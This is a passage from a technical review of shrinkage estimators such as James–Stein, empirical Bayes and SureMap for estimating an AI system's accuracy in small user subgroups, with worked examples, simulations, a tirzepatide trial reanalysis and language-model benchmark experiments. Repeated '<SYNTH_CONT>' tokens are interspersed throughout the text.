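| Older men | 20 | 75% | 85% | 79.3% |

If the outside figures were exactly right and there were three independent margins, $D$ would have a median of about 2.4, so even then the evaluator would typically use less than half of the correction.

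She would get the same result if she recorded errors instead of correct answers. Shrinkage toward a common mean doesn't always have this property, as Vassend and colleagues show with an example from Efron and Morris. If 40% of a sample of Chicago's cars are foreign and an analyst combines this figure with 18 batting averages, she shrinks the 40% toward an overall mean of about 27%. If she records the 60% of domestic cars instead, she shrinks that figure down too, and the two estimates add up to less than 100%. An outside margin avoids this problem because it changes with the coding, so an accuracy of 81% for women becomes an error rate of 19%.

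If the outside evaluation had a different mix of ages, its published figure for older people, the fourth margin, might not be the 77% that the other three imply. The evaluator then can't match all four figures, and her answer will depend on which one she leaves out.

### Margins cannot correct interactions

In the table, the constrained estimates add 10 points more to older people than to younger people of the same sex, and 1 point more to men than to women of the same age. Each stratum's adjustment is the sum of an amount for its sex and an amount for its age band, which statisticians call *main effects*. The adjustments always take this form when the variance per case is the same in every stratum and the margins average strata in proportion to their test cases. An *interaction* is whatever the main effects don't account for, such as a system doing unusually badly for older women in particular.

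The direct estimates contain a large interaction. Accuracy is 25 points lower for older women than for younger women, but only 5 points lower for older men than for younger men. The difference between these gaps is 20 points, with a standard error of about 14. The constrained and James–Stein estimates have the same difference and standard error, so the outside figures can't remove the difference if it is noise or help show whether it is real.

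Dempsey and Taylor (2025), in *Improving prediction in M-estimation by integrating external information from heterogeneous populations*, consider an outside study that fitted a regression on some variables and an internal study that adds others. They prove that, in large samples, the outside coefficients do not improve the estimated coefficients of the added variables. Their theorem covers logistic regression, the standard model for right-or-wrong outcomes. If the outside evaluation published only one-attribute margins, the interactions are the added variables.

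In disaggregated evaluation, evaluators examine combinations of attributes largely because the attributes may interact. Shrinking toward one-attribute margins improves estimates of the main effects but adds no information about whether a combination has a problem of its own.

### The limits on the total gain

Suppose there are $G$ strata and the evaluator divides each squared error by the stratum's variance before adding them up. Each direct estimate then contributes 1 to the risk, for a total of $G$. If the outside margins exactly match the true internal ones, the condition known as *compatibility*, the constrained estimates have a risk of $G-q$, because each independent margin removes one direction of error. The plain James–Stein estimator (without the cap) has a risk of

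$$G-(q-2)^2\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{D}\right]$$

which equals $G-q+2$ under compatibility. Having to learn from the data how far to trust the outside figures costs two units of risk.

Two sexes, five age bands and four languages give 40 strata and 11 published margins. Two of the 11 follow from the others, since all three attributes average to the same overall accuracy, so $q$ is 9. The plain James–Stein estimator can therefore lower the risk from 40 to 33 at best, a drop of 17.5%. Capping the shrinkage at 100% increases the drop to about 19%, and full use of correct margins increases it to 22.5%. For two attributes with two categories each, the same reasoning gives the capped estimator a best-case risk of 65% of the direct estimates' risk, close to the 62% that Yang and colleagues found in a simulation of that design.

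These savings are small compared with those from stratum-level targets. In the previous section, a correct target for each of 20 strata reduced the risk from 20 to 2. The limit on savings also falls as the evaluator adds attributes. The 32 strata in the diabetes data have 8 independent margins, so the plain estimator can save at most 19%. Splitting these strata further by five languages would lower this limit to about 6%.

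An outside evaluator could help much more by publishing results for pairs of attributes, such as accuracy for each sex within each age band. In the 40-stratum example, tables for all three pairs would raise the number of independent figures from 9 to 28 and the largest possible saving from 17.5% to 65%. They would also give some information about interactions between two attributes, but not among all three.

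### The gain for a single stratum

The total saving is not spread evenly across strata. Suppose there are two attributes, they are independent of each other among the test cases, and the variance per case is the same everywhere. A stratum has $n_g$ of the evaluator's $n$ test cases, and its two margins have $n_a$ and $n_b$. Full use of correct outside margins then cuts the variance of the stratum's estimate by the fraction

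$$n_g\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_b}-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If an evaluation has 1,000 cases, of which 200 are from people over 80, 50 from Spanish speakers and 10 from Spanish speakers over 80, the variance for this last group falls by 24%. This is the share of cases from people who are over 80, speak Spanish or both (240 of 1,000). If both attributes were rare, at 2% of the cases each, the reduction would be only about 4%. The strata that benefit least are a small part of every margin they belong to, and they usually also have the fewest cases.

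A third attribute makes the gain smaller still, because the fraction becomes the share of cases that match the stratum on at least two of the three attributes. For the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data, this share is about 13%, assuming the attributes are independent, and nearly all of it comes from the 620 women over 80. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would drop from 16.3 to about 15.2 points. Perfect outside figures for every sex, age band and ethnicity would therefore help about as much as one extra test case. Plain James–Stein would keep only three-quarters of this reduction in variance.

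### Why wrong figures do not raise the total risk

The constrained estimates depend completely on the outside figures being right. Suppose the 40 strata share 1,000 test cases with the variance per case used above, and every outside figure is too high by the same amount:

| Outside figures too high by | Direct | Constrained | Plain James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40 | 31 | 33 |
| 2 points | 40 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
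| 4 points | 40 | 41 | 36.9 |
| 10 points | 40 | 93.5 | 39.3 |

Errors of only 4 points in the outside figures make the constrained estimates slightly worse than the direct ones. The James–Stein estimates are never worse than the direct ones, because these errors enter their risk formula only through $D$, which is always positive.

Rosenman and colleagues prove this for noisy outside figures as well. They hold the outside figures fixed and apply Stein's identity to the internal estimates alone. If the risk is lower for every possible set of outside figures, it is also lower on average over all of them. This argument holds even if the outside figures are inaccurate, biased or not normally distributed.

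The argument requires the internal estimates to be independent of the outside figures, meaning that their distribution is the same whatever those figures turn out to be. An evaluator can break this condition without noticing if the outside figures come from a pool that includes her own records, as in the shared audits that New York City allows, or from a developer who tested the system on the same public questions she used.

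If a fraction $a$ of the cases behind every outside figure are the evaluator's own, the gap between the outside margins and hers is multiplied by $1-a$, and $D$ by $(1-a)^2$. The plain estimator therefore moves the strata $1/(1-a)$ times as far as it should. An overlap of 30% removes about 18% of the reduction in total risk. At 50% the reduction is gone, and beyond that the total risk is higher than for the direct estimates. So a small overlap does little harm, but an evaluator who supplied most of a pool shouldn't shrink toward it.

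Even independent outside figures can be too noisy to match exactly. Yang and colleagues assume that the external sample is much larger than the internal one. In simulations by Han and colleagues with 1,000 cases on each side, forcing agreement with the outside figures could increase the risk even when the two populations were identical. Dempsey and Taylor account for this noise by adding the outside figures' covariance matrix, $V$, so that $CSC'$ becomes $CSC'+V$ in the formula for AI scores. If a margin has 50 internal cases and an outside figure based on 200, and there are no other margins, the target closes 80% of the gap instead of all of it. Their James–Stein version shrinks toward this target and has a similar guarantee in large samples. It requires the outside figures' standard errors. Evaluators often don't publish these, but an accuracy and a number of cases are enough to calculate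 one.

Other methods try to keep only the good outside figures. Zhai and Han (2024), in *Integrating external summary information under population heterogeneity and information uncertainty*, describe one that selects figures consistent with the internal data and allows for their uncertainty. This could work better than James–Stein shrinkage when a few margins are badly wrong and the others are right, because the James–Stein weight is the same for all margins and one bad margin lowers the benefit of the rest. But Han and colleagues, who cite this method, knew of no earlier one for general regression models that guarantees an improvement however the populations differ.

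### Six right-or-wrong outcomes

Theorem 2 assumes normal errors, and with right-or-wrong scores no estimator can have exactly the same guarantee. *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* (1982) gives the general result, which applies here because six test cases have only seven possible scores. Part of the reason is that if a system is always right in some strata and always wrong in the others, the direct estimates have no error, so a rule that moves a score of 6/6 or 0/6 can only make them worse. Real systems are rarely so extreme, and shrinkage can still lower the risk over the range of accuracies that an evaluator is likely to meet, but she can't claim that it does so for every possible set of true accuracies.

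The estimated variances cause a more practical problem. If the evaluator calculates each stratum's variance from its own score, a stratum with six correct answers out of six gets a variance of zero. The formula for $y_c$ then leaves its estimate at 100%, even though that estimate is one of the least reliable in the evaluation. The least-squares fit that Yang and colleagues use avoids this because it weights strata by their number of cases. But the variance estimate that sets $\nu$ still treats such a stratum as free of noise, which leads to too little shrinkage. For a stratum with a single case, that variance estimate is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero.

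Small categories are common in real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues note that some of the 23 categories in FrontierMath, a set of about 300 advanced mathematics problems, contain fewer than three problems. The Bayesian method they recommend starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. For six correct answers out of six, this gives a standard deviation of 11 points instead of zero. An evaluator could use the variances from this method in $S$, or use one variance per case for all strata, as in the worked example. Bowyer and colleagues show that the normal approximation fails for intervals around individual scores, but they don't test either fix in a shrinkage estimator.

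They also warn that questions often come in clusters, such as several about the same passage of text. Answers within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, so the usual formula underestimates the variances in $S$, which makes the shrinkage too weak.

If $S$ is fixed in advance and the evaluator weights errors by $S^{-1}$, however, the total risk depends much less on whether the individual strata are normal. The estimator changes the direct estimates only through the gaps between margins. When the changes in squared error are summed with these weights, each stratum's score affects the total only through its contribution to the margins. The total reduction in expected squared error therefore depends only on the distribution of the evaluator's own margins $Cy$. A margin with several hundred cases is close to normal even if some of its strata have only six, so the normal approximation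 can be good for the total risk and still be very poor for any one small stratum. It gets worse for the total when a margin is small, or when accuracy varies so much between strata that a single variance per case is clearly wrong.

A linear adjustment can also push an estimate above 100%. If a stratum has six correct answers out of six and its margins require an increase of 9 points, its constrained estimate is 109%. The transformation that Efron and Morris used for batting averages is hard to apply here because a margin is an average of accuracies, not of transformed accuracies.

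Han and colleagues avoid impossible values by using logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. As the number of cases grows, their estimator has lower risk than the internal-only fit, however different the two populations are within their mathematical framework. But they tested it with 300 or 1,000 internal cases and a seven-term model, far more data per term than six cases per stratum. If every stratum has its own term, the estimated odds are infinite in any stratum where the system gets everything right, so the direct estimate doesn't exist on the log-odds scale. The evaluator would have to leave out some interactions or use a method that keeps the odds finite, and either would change the estimator that the theorem describes.

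Han and colleagues also tried the method on real yes-or-no outcomes, predicting high-grade prostate cancer from data on about 400 men, with published coefficients from a trial of 5,519 men as the outside information. Forcing agreement with the published coefficients raised the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.131 to between 0.144 and 0.148 on the roughly 800 men set aside for testing. The James–Stein versions put between 93% and 98% of the weight on the internal fit and scored almost exactly the same as the internal fit alone.

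## Results from simulations and a weight-loss trial

The only direct tests of the estimator for coarse outside margins are a simulation and a reanalysis of a weight-loss trial, both in *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects*. The estimator's errors can be measured only in the simulation, because the true effects in the trial are unknown.

### Total error in the simulation

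Each simulated trial had 500 participants in four strata, formed by two yes-or-no attributes. About half received a treatment, so an average stratum had roughly 62 treated and 62 untreated people. The outcome was continuous, with normal errors. The outside study supplied treatment effects for three margins. Yang and colleagues made all three differ from the true internal effects by the same percentage, which they raised from 0 to 10% in steps of 0.2 percentage points. They ran 5,000 trials at each step.

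When the margins matched exactly, the James–Stein estimates had 62% of the direct estimates' total risk. An empirical Bayes estimator that combines the same two sets of estimates had 78%, because it put more weight on the direct ones. As the mismatch grew, the constrained estimates got much worse, as did those from a ridge estimator, which penalizes departures from the outside margins instead of forbidding them. The James–Stein estimates had lower total risk than the direct ones at every level of mismatch tested.

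This 62% is close to the theoretical 65% for the capped estimator, which Yang and colleagues used, and well below the 75% for the plain one. The simulated and theoretical figures needn't agree exactly, because the theory weights each stratum's squared error by the inverse of its variance, while the simulation weighted it by the stratum's size. By the same theory, constrained estimates would have only 25% of the risk if the margins matched perfectly. James–Stein therefore achieved only about half of the possible reduction in risk, but it protects against margins that don't match.

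The simulation used normal errors, which are the theorem's main assumption. It is a good check that the method still works when the analyst has to estimate the variances, but it doesn't show what happens when the errors are far from normal. It also covers only one kind of mismatch, in which every margin is off by the same percentage, but an evaluator could easily have one outside figure that is badly wrong and several that are right.

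### Coverage and individual strata

Yang and colleagues also calculated standard 95% intervals around the James–Stein estimates. Across the four strata and all levels of mismatch, the intervals contained the true effect between 86.7% and 96.5% of the time, averaging 92.67%. With 5,000 repetitions, each percentage varies by only about half a point by chance, so the lowest ones are too far below 95% to be due to chance.

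The low coverage is more likely to come from bias in the estimates when the margins don't match, and from their non-normal distribution, than from the variance estimates, which were slightly too large on average. The intervals allow for neither the bias nor the non-normality. They also change abruptly when the formula puts all the weight on the constrained estimates, because the method then switches to those estimates' variance, which treats the outside margins as certainly right. With three matching margins and equal variance per person, this should happen in about 20% of samples. If the margins are slightly wrong, it will still happen fairly often, and the interval will then be narrow and off-centre.

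Yang and colleagues found that shrinkage reduced total risk but did not always reduce risk in individual strata, as expected from the theory in the earlier sections.

Related methods have the same difficulty with intervals. For intervals with a 90% target, Rosenman and colleagues reported average coverage between 88% and 97%, but a minimum of 53%. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) describes intervals that aim for correct coverage only on average across strata. In samples from a large trial, with the whole trial's effects taken as the truth, average coverage stayed above 95% and the intervals were 15% to 50% shorter than those from the trial data alone. But coverage could still be much lower in a particular stratum, and an evaluator interested in one small group can't tell from the average whether that group is an exception.

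### Tirzepatide by race and sex

SURMOUNT-1 was a 72-week trial of the weight-loss drug tirzepatide in adults without diabetes who had obesity, or were overweight and had a related condition. It randomly assigned 2,539 people in nine countries to one of three doses or a placebo. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Tirzepatide in Japanese Participants With Obesity*, 1,792 of them were White and 276 were Asian.

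Yang and colleagues compared the 5 mg dose with the placebo in each combination of race and sex, using only participants with complete data. This left 530 White women but only 50 Asian women, or about 25 per arm if evenly split. For outside margins, they used published results by race and by sex from two trials of semaglutide, a related drug. Like SURMOUNT-1, STEP 1 enrolled people without diabetes. STEP 2 enrolled people with diabetes, who tend to lose less weight on these drugs. Among White participants, semaglutide reduced body weight by 13.1% relative to placebo in STEP 1 and by 7.2% in STEP 2.

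With STEP 1 as the outside source, the direct estimates got a weight of 0.88:

| Weight loss relative to placebo | Direct estimate (95% interval) | James–Stein with STEP 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 14.41% (12.92 to 15.90) | 14.53% (13.16 to 15.89) |
| Asian women | 10.22% (5.86 to 14.58) | 10.19% (6.21 to 14.05) |
| Difference between them | 4.19 points, p = 0.07 | 4.34 points, p = 0.04 |

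With STEP 2, the weight on the direct estimates rose to 0.98, and the estimate for White women was 14.30%, very close to the direct one. Forcing agreement with STEP 2 would have given 8.63%, with an interval from 8.24% to 9.01%, far below the direct interval. The constrained interval is also implausibly narrow, at 0.8 points wide compared with 2.8 for STEP 2's own interval for White participants, because the constrained estimate treats the outside figures as exact. The James–Stein weight prevented nearly all of this distortion, which is the most useful result of the trial analysis for anyone worried about a bad outside source.

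STEP 1 doesn't seem to have matched closely either. If its margins had been exactly right, the direct estimates would typically have had a weight of about 0.6 or less, assuming similar variance per person across strata. Part of the gap may be noise, since STEP 1's interval for White participants is 2.1 points wide. Semaglutide is also a different drug, and the STEP figures come from intention-to-treat analyses, which aim to include everyone the trial randomised, whereas Yang and colleagues left out people without complete data.

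Those omissions could also bias the direct estimates. The US drug regulator's review of SURMOUNT-1, the FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, lists final weights as missing for 21.6% of the placebo group, compared with about 10% of the groups on the two higher doses. The FDA's main analysis filled in the missing values. If people on placebo were more likely to leave when they weren't losing weight, results from only those who remained would overstate weight loss on placebo and understate the drug's effect. The theorem compares James–Stein with an unbiased direct estimate, so it does not account for this bias.

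### From p = 0.07 to p = 0.04

Yang and colleagues say the method detected a difference between White and Asian women that the internal data alone did not. According to the published intervals, the estimated difference grew by only 0.15 points, while its standard error fell from about 2.35 to about 2.12 points. The larger difference with the old standard error would give a p-value of about 0.065, while the old difference with the smaller standard error would give about 0.048. So the change in significance comes mostly from the narrower intervals, which are the part of the method that performed worst in the simulation.

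If the intervals here had the simulation's average coverage of 92.67%, and the only problem were that the standard errors are too small, the standard errors would have to be about 9% larger. Roughly corrected in this way, the p-value would rise from 0.04 to 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The article also gives a p-value for only one of the at least 15 possible comparisons between strata defined by race and sex. Even without these problems, p-values of 0.07 and 0.04 represent nearly the same strength of evidence, and the two sets of estimates are almost identical.

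*Comparative Efficacy and Safety of Tirzepatide in Asian and Non‐Asian Adults* (Kamrul‐Hasan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside evidence on whether the drug works less well for Asian patients. It pooled trials of the 15 mg or maximum tolerated dose. Weight loss relative to placebo was 18.16% in the two trials from China and Japan and 17.92% in mostly non-Asian trials (p = 0.94). This doesn't support a large racial difference, but it doesn't refute one among women at 5 mg. The Asian trials had only 148 people on the drug, about half or more of them men, and differed from the others in many ways besides race. Kamrul‐Hasan and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof of equivalence.

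In the SURMOUNT-1 analysis, the weights responded sensibly to two outside sources of very different quality. The analysis can't show that the James–Stein estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, because the true effects are unknown.

### Related estimators under larger mismatches

Two related estimators have been tested in wider simulations, including some with yes-or-no outcomes. In simulated logistic regressions, Han and colleagues changed the outside population in six ways, one at a time, such as shifting the average of some covariates or the strength of their effects. When the populations differed a lot, forcing the estimates to agree with the outside study could produce a much higher risk than ignoring it. The risk of the James–Stein estimates stayed below the internal-only risk, except that it was occasionally very slightly higher when the differences were severe. These small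 exceptions don't contradict the estimators' guarantee, which holds only as samples grow large. James–Stein also reduced risk more than the empirical Bayes estimators they tested.

In the prostate cancer data, the James–Stein method heavily discounted the outside source. The coefficient for an abnormal rectal examination was 0.07 in the internal fit, 1.05 in one of the constrained fits, and between 0.08 and 0.13 in the James–Stein versions. The comparison of predictions used a single random split of the data, so the James–Stein versions' tiny advantage over the internal fit could easily be chance.

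Dempsey and Taylor tested more extreme mismatches. They simulated an internal study of 200 people and an external study of 20,000, with coefficients of 0.5 shifted by up to 0.3 between them. The target estimate, which assumes that the two sources agree, beat the internal-only estimate when the shift was small. The James–Stein version had lower prediction error than the internal-only estimate at every shift. They built 90% intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate many times on randomly reweighted data. Average coverage declined slightly as the mismatch grew in linear regression, but stayed close to 90% in logistic regression. These averages cover many coefficients and come from only 200 simulated datasets, so coverage for one coefficient could be much lower.

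Dempsey and Taylor's real example used a study of phone messages that encourage medical interns to walk more. With 1,253 interns from 2023 as the outside study and 859 from 2024 as the internal one, the James–Stein estimates stayed close to those from the internal data alone. They attribute this to differences between the cohorts and to the large 2024 sample. When they instead split the 2024 interns at random, with 90% as the outside study and 10% as the internal one, the estimates moved noticeably toward the target and the intervals narrowed. This second comparison is close to an ideal case for borrowing, because both groups are samples from the same population.

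### From treatment effects to accuracy scores

These studies estimated treatment effects, and none measured the accuracy of an AI system. A treatment effect is a difference, so any shift in outcomes that is the same with and without the drug cancels out. Dempsey and Taylor simulated such a case, in which the two populations had different outcomes in general but the same treatment effects, and the target estimate was the most accurate throughout. Such a shift does not cancel out of a single accuracy score, so if the outside evaluation used harder questions, all its margins will be too low for the evaluator's own test. She would have similar protection only if she estimated the difference in accuracy between two systems that both evaluations had tested.

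A difference between two averages is noisier than a single average. With equal arms and the same spread of outcomes, its variance is about four times that of a single average over everyone in the stratum. An average stratum in the simulation of Yang and colleagues, with 125 people, was therefore about as noisy as an AI stratum with 31 test cases, and the estimate for the 50 Asian women was about as noisy as one from 12 or 13 test cases. The studies are therefore more relevant to small user groups than their sample sizes suggest, though still not relevant to a stratum with six cases.

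The number of strata has a larger effect on the gain. Three margins provide most of the information about four strata, so the simulated design is unusually favourable. In the earlier example with 40 strata, the best possible saving was only about half the simulation's 38%.

Right-or-wrong scores create another problem, which did not arise in the main simulation or the weight-loss trial because both had continuous outcomes. In strata as small as six cases, standard intervals around direct estimates miss the true accuracy too often even before shrinkage, so the simulation's 92.67% average coverage is probably optimistic for AI scores. The logistic simulations come closer to this setting, but they had far more data per coefficient than a tiny stratum provides. In those simulations, Dempsey and Taylor also tried Firth's correction, a standard adjustment to logistic regression that keeps the estimated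 odds finite when every answer in a stratum is correct, and it lowered the prediction error. The correction may help with such strata, but they did not test it on strata as small as six cases.

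## Experiments on AI evaluation data with known answers

Researchers can measure an estimator's error on real AI data if they have far more graded cases than an ordinary evaluator does. They treat each stratum's average over the whole dataset as its true value, draw a small random sample, calculate the competing estimates from it and compare them with the true values. They repeat this many times and average each method's error.

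These tests can't show the effects of a biased sample, because the small sample and the true values come from the same population. They also tend to leave out the rarest groups, whose true values are uncertain even in the full dataset.

Most of the experiments use data from other strata in the same small sample. A few use external data, either other organisations' results for the same strata or other systems' results on the same questions. None uses external figures for margins alone, so the findings apply to the 2026 estimator only by analogy.

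### Hospital patients

An early test, *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), studied systems that give each patient a risk score. Its method fits a regression to the scores, using each patient's outcome, demographic group and other characteristics, and then calculates each group's performance from the fitted regression. The method borrows information across groups only within the evaluation data. One experiment simulated five million people and drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000. Another treated 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. The method's advantage over direct estimates was largest in the smallest groups and the smallest samples.

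The simulations also showed how the method can fail. When the simulated scores contained interactions between attributes, a regression without interactions estimated the AUC, a common measure of how well scores rank patients, with much higher error than the direct estimates. When there were no interactions, a regression that included them did worse than the simpler one. Miller and colleagues recommend checking each regression on held-out data against a flexible curve fitted to each group separately, and using the direct estimates if the regression does worse. In their simulations, this check identified the cases where the regression did badly. The method's confidence intervals were slightly too narrow.

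Herlihy and colleagues used the same hospital records to compare five methods, including a James–Stein estimator. They trained a readmission model on a quarter of the records and treated the other 73,988 admissions as the truth. They drew 20 samples of 5,000, spread over the 32 strata in proportion to each stratum's size, and measured six metrics, such as accuracy and the false negative rate.

Their own method, structured regression, predicts each stratum's score from indicators for race, age band, sex and the stratum itself, plus seven clinical features. A penalty, set by cross-validation on the sample, pulls the coefficients toward zero. With no penalty the method returns the direct estimates, and with a very large one it gives every stratum the same value. The James–Stein and empirical Bayes versions are simpler and shrink every stratum's estimate toward the overall average.

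All three methods had much lower error than the direct estimates and the method of Miller and colleagues, especially in strata with 25 or fewer patients. Structured regression tended to be best in these small strata and empirical Bayes was best by a small margin in the larger ones, but the three were close. This is direct evidence that shrinkage helps with small user groups, though the methods again borrowed information from within the dataset rather than from external estimates.

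The test may have been fairly easy for shrinkage. For three of the six metrics, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between strata in a sample of 5,000. When the true values are close together, almost any method that pulls estimates toward a common average will do well.

The experiment also supports one of the fixes suggested earlier for strata in which every answer is correct. Herlihy and colleagues assumed the same variance per case in every stratum and estimated it from the whole sample, so no stratum could get a variance of zero. Standard intervals around the direct estimates then had close to their stated coverage. When they estimated each stratum's variance separately, the intervals missed the true value too often. Structured regression also kept good coverage, with intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to build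 intervals for the other two shrinkage methods.

### Language-model benchmarks

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested empirical Bayes on language models. The strata were mostly topics or tasks within question-answering benchmarks, and each benchmark had from 40 to more than 200 of them. The researchers evaluated four small open models, treated accuracy on the full benchmark as the truth, and drew 1,000 samples from each benchmark. In most experiments, the smallest strata had about ten questions.

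This estimator works like the empirical Bayes estimator described earlier, except that the target comes from a regression. The regression predicts a model's accuracy on a topic from the topic's text, the model's stated confidence and which model it is.

On average, the mean squared error was 30% below that of the direct estimates and 20% below that of the regression alone. A 30% cut in squared error lowers the typical error by only about 16%, and is worth about as much as having 43% more questions. In a separate experiment, Fogliato and colleagues gave every stratum the same number of questions:

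| Questions per stratum | Regression alone: squared error relative to direct | Empirical Bayes: squared error relative to direct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

These are medians over the benchmarks. With ten questions per stratum, empirical Bayes improved the estimates by the same amount as adding two or three questions to each stratum. This is a real gain, but ten questions per stratum is still far too few.

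When Fogliato and colleagues removed features one group at a time from the regression that set the shrinkage target, the AI model's identity and confidence mattered most, while the topic's text made little difference. The regression predicted nearly the same accuracy for a given model on every topic, so the estimator mostly shrank each topic's accuracy estimate toward that model's own average.

On questions with free-text answers, empirical Bayes cut the squared error by 55% on one benchmark and 21% on another, but raised it by 60% on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The direct estimates on BIG-bench were already good, with a typical error of about 3 points, which shrinkage raised to about 4. Eight further experiments used census, criminal justice and school data, with strata formed from attributes such as race, age and sex. Empirical Bayes was at least as accurate as the alternatives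 in six of them. The other two had fewer than ten strata, and the regression alone was more accurate, probably because it is hard to estimate how much to shrink from so few strata.

The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones, and for most benchmarks they contained the true value at least 90% of the time. This coverage is an average over strata, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee it for any particular stratum.

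### How SureMap works

Shrinking every stratum toward one average ignores the traits that strata share. Hispanic women over 80 share an age band with some strata and a sex with others, and results from both are relevant. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses these shared traits. It works for a single evaluator or for several *clients*, meaning organisations that use the same AI system and evaluate it on their own data.

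SureMap starts with a *prior*, an assumption about how the true values vary before anyone looks at the test results. With two attributes, the true error rate for sex $s$ and age band $a$ is

$$\mu_{sa}=\theta_{sa}+\tau_0 z+\tau_{\text{sex}}z_s+\tau_{\text{age}}z_a+\tau_{\text{both}}z_{sa}$$

Here $\theta_{sa}$ is a starting value, and each $z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. All strata share the first draw, strata of the same sex share $z_s$, strata in the same age band share $z_a$, and each stratum has its own last draw. The four $\tau$ values set how large each kind of effect tends to be. For example, if $\tau_{\text{both}}$ is zero, there are no interactions, and age makes the same difference for men as for women.

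The prior implies a covariance matrix $\Lambda$ for the true values, in which strata with more attributes in common are more strongly correlated. As before, let $y$ be the direct estimates and $S$ the diagonal matrix of their variances. The SureMap estimate is the most probable set of true values given the data:

$$\hat\mu=y-A\,(y-\theta),\qquad A=S(S+\Lambda)^{-1}$$

This is the matrix version of the empirical Bayes fraction $v_i/(v_i+A)$ from the earlier section, where $A$ was a single variance. Each stratum's estimate moves toward a value that depends mainly on the strata most like it.

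Three attributes give eight $\tau$ values, regardless of the number of strata. If all of them are very large, SureMap returns the direct estimates. If $\tau_0$ is large and the rest are zero, every stratum gets the overall average. The data therefore have to determine which kind of borrowing is appropriate.

### Tuning without a second sample

An evaluator could set the $\tau$ values by holding back some of her test cases, but she has few to spare. SureMap instead uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates an estimator's total error from the same data. Apart from a constant, the estimate is

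$$(\hat\mu-y)'S^{-1}(\hat\mu-y)-2\,\mathrm{tr}(A)$$

The first term is the total squared distance the estimates have moved, measured in standard errors. The second lowers the total to account for the noise that shrinkage removes. Each diagonal entry of $A$ is the fraction by which the method discounts a stratum's own score, and the trace is their sum. Large moves are worthwhile only if noise would explain their size. A computer searches for the $\tau$ values that minimize the total.

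In the simplest case, the result is almost the James–Stein estimator. Suppose there are $p$ strata with equal variances $s^2$, and every estimate moves the same fraction $a$ of the way to a fixed target. If $D$ is the total squared distance between the estimates and their targets, the expression becomes $a^2D/s^2-2ap$, which is smallest at $a=ps^2/D$. James and Stein's fraction has $p-2$ in place of $p$, because the risk estimate treats $a$ as fixed in advance, although $a$ is calculated from the same data. SureMap has the same problem with its $\tau$ values, so the James–Stein guarantee doesn't apply to it.

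### SureMap with one client

With a single client, SureMap sets the starting values to zero and borrows only internally. Khodak and colleagues tested it on three datasets:

- Hospital records of diabetes patients, with a simple model that predicts where patients go when they leave hospital. Six categories of race, two sexes and three age bands give 36 strata.
- US census records, with the language model Llama 3 70B predicting from eight examples whether someone earns more than $50,000. The strata again combine race, sex and age.
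- Recorded speech, with the smallest version of the speech recogniser Whisper. Nine age bands and three categories of sex give 27 strata.

The experiments used each stratum's average over all the data as its true value. They excluded strata with fewer than 40 cases and used 200 random samples at each of several sample sizes.

On the hospital and census data, SureMap had significantly lower average error than the direct estimates, the overall average, a James–Stein estimator and structured regression. The improvement was largest in small strata. On the speech data, it did about as well as James–Stein.

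When data were very scarce, the James–Stein estimator often did worse than reporting the overall average for every stratum. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares James–Stein only with the direct estimates. If 20 equally large strata all have the same true value, the direct estimates have a total risk of 20 units, James–Stein shrinkage toward the strata's own average has a risk of 3, and the overall average has a risk of 1. The two extra units again come from having to estimate how much to shrink. An evaluator with very little data estimates this poorly, and would do better to assume that the strata are alike. But she can't tell from so little data whether they are alike, and on the speech data the overall average did poorly in the small strata even when it had the lowest error across all strata.

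The theorem also protects this James–Stein baseline less than one might expect. Khodak and colleagues and Herlihy and colleagues both used a version of Bock's estimator that replaces her effective number of strata with the actual number. Khodak and colleagues derive it by minimising an upper bound on the sum of the strata's squared errors, each divided by its stratum's variance. That sum gives the smallest strata the least weight, whereas the experiments report unweighted averages over strata, in which a stratum of six counts as much as one of 600.

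SureMap still performed well but no longer beat the earlier methods when the metric was squared prediction error, which a few extreme cases can dominate. It also makes strata look more alike than they are, which matters for decisions about fairness.

### SureMap with many clients

With several clients, SureMap gives the starting values $\theta$ a prior of the same additive form, estimates $\theta$ from all the clients' results together, and then shrinks the estimates for each client's strata toward it. Each client has to share only the average and number of cases for each stratum, plus an estimate of the variance per case. This is external borrowing from summary figures, but the figures are for strata.

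Khodak and colleagues first tried choosing $\theta$ by minimising the risk estimate directly. This did worse than evaluating each client alone when there were only a few clients. With one client, the risk estimate is lowest when $\theta$ equals the direct estimates, so nothing shrinks. They solved the problem by giving $\theta$ its own prior.

In the main test, which used US census data, Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on people in California and treated each of 50 other states and territories as a client. Each client had up to 54 strata, defined by nine categories of race, two sexes and three age bands. With samples of a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the average absolute error of the direct estimates, about the same improvement as quadrupling the number of test cases. The error fell in 48 of the 50 places, and the size of the improvement depended only loosely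 on how unusual a place was.

This experiment also contains the closest known-answer test of James–Stein shrinkage toward outside figures. One baseline shrank the estimates for each client's strata toward the averages for the same strata among all the other clients. It usually improved on the direct estimates by less than SureMap did, but it improved on them in all 50 places, including the two where SureMap was worse than the direct estimates. With plenty of data, the two methods performed equally well. On this evidence, an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid making estimates worse could reasonably prefer the James–Stein version.

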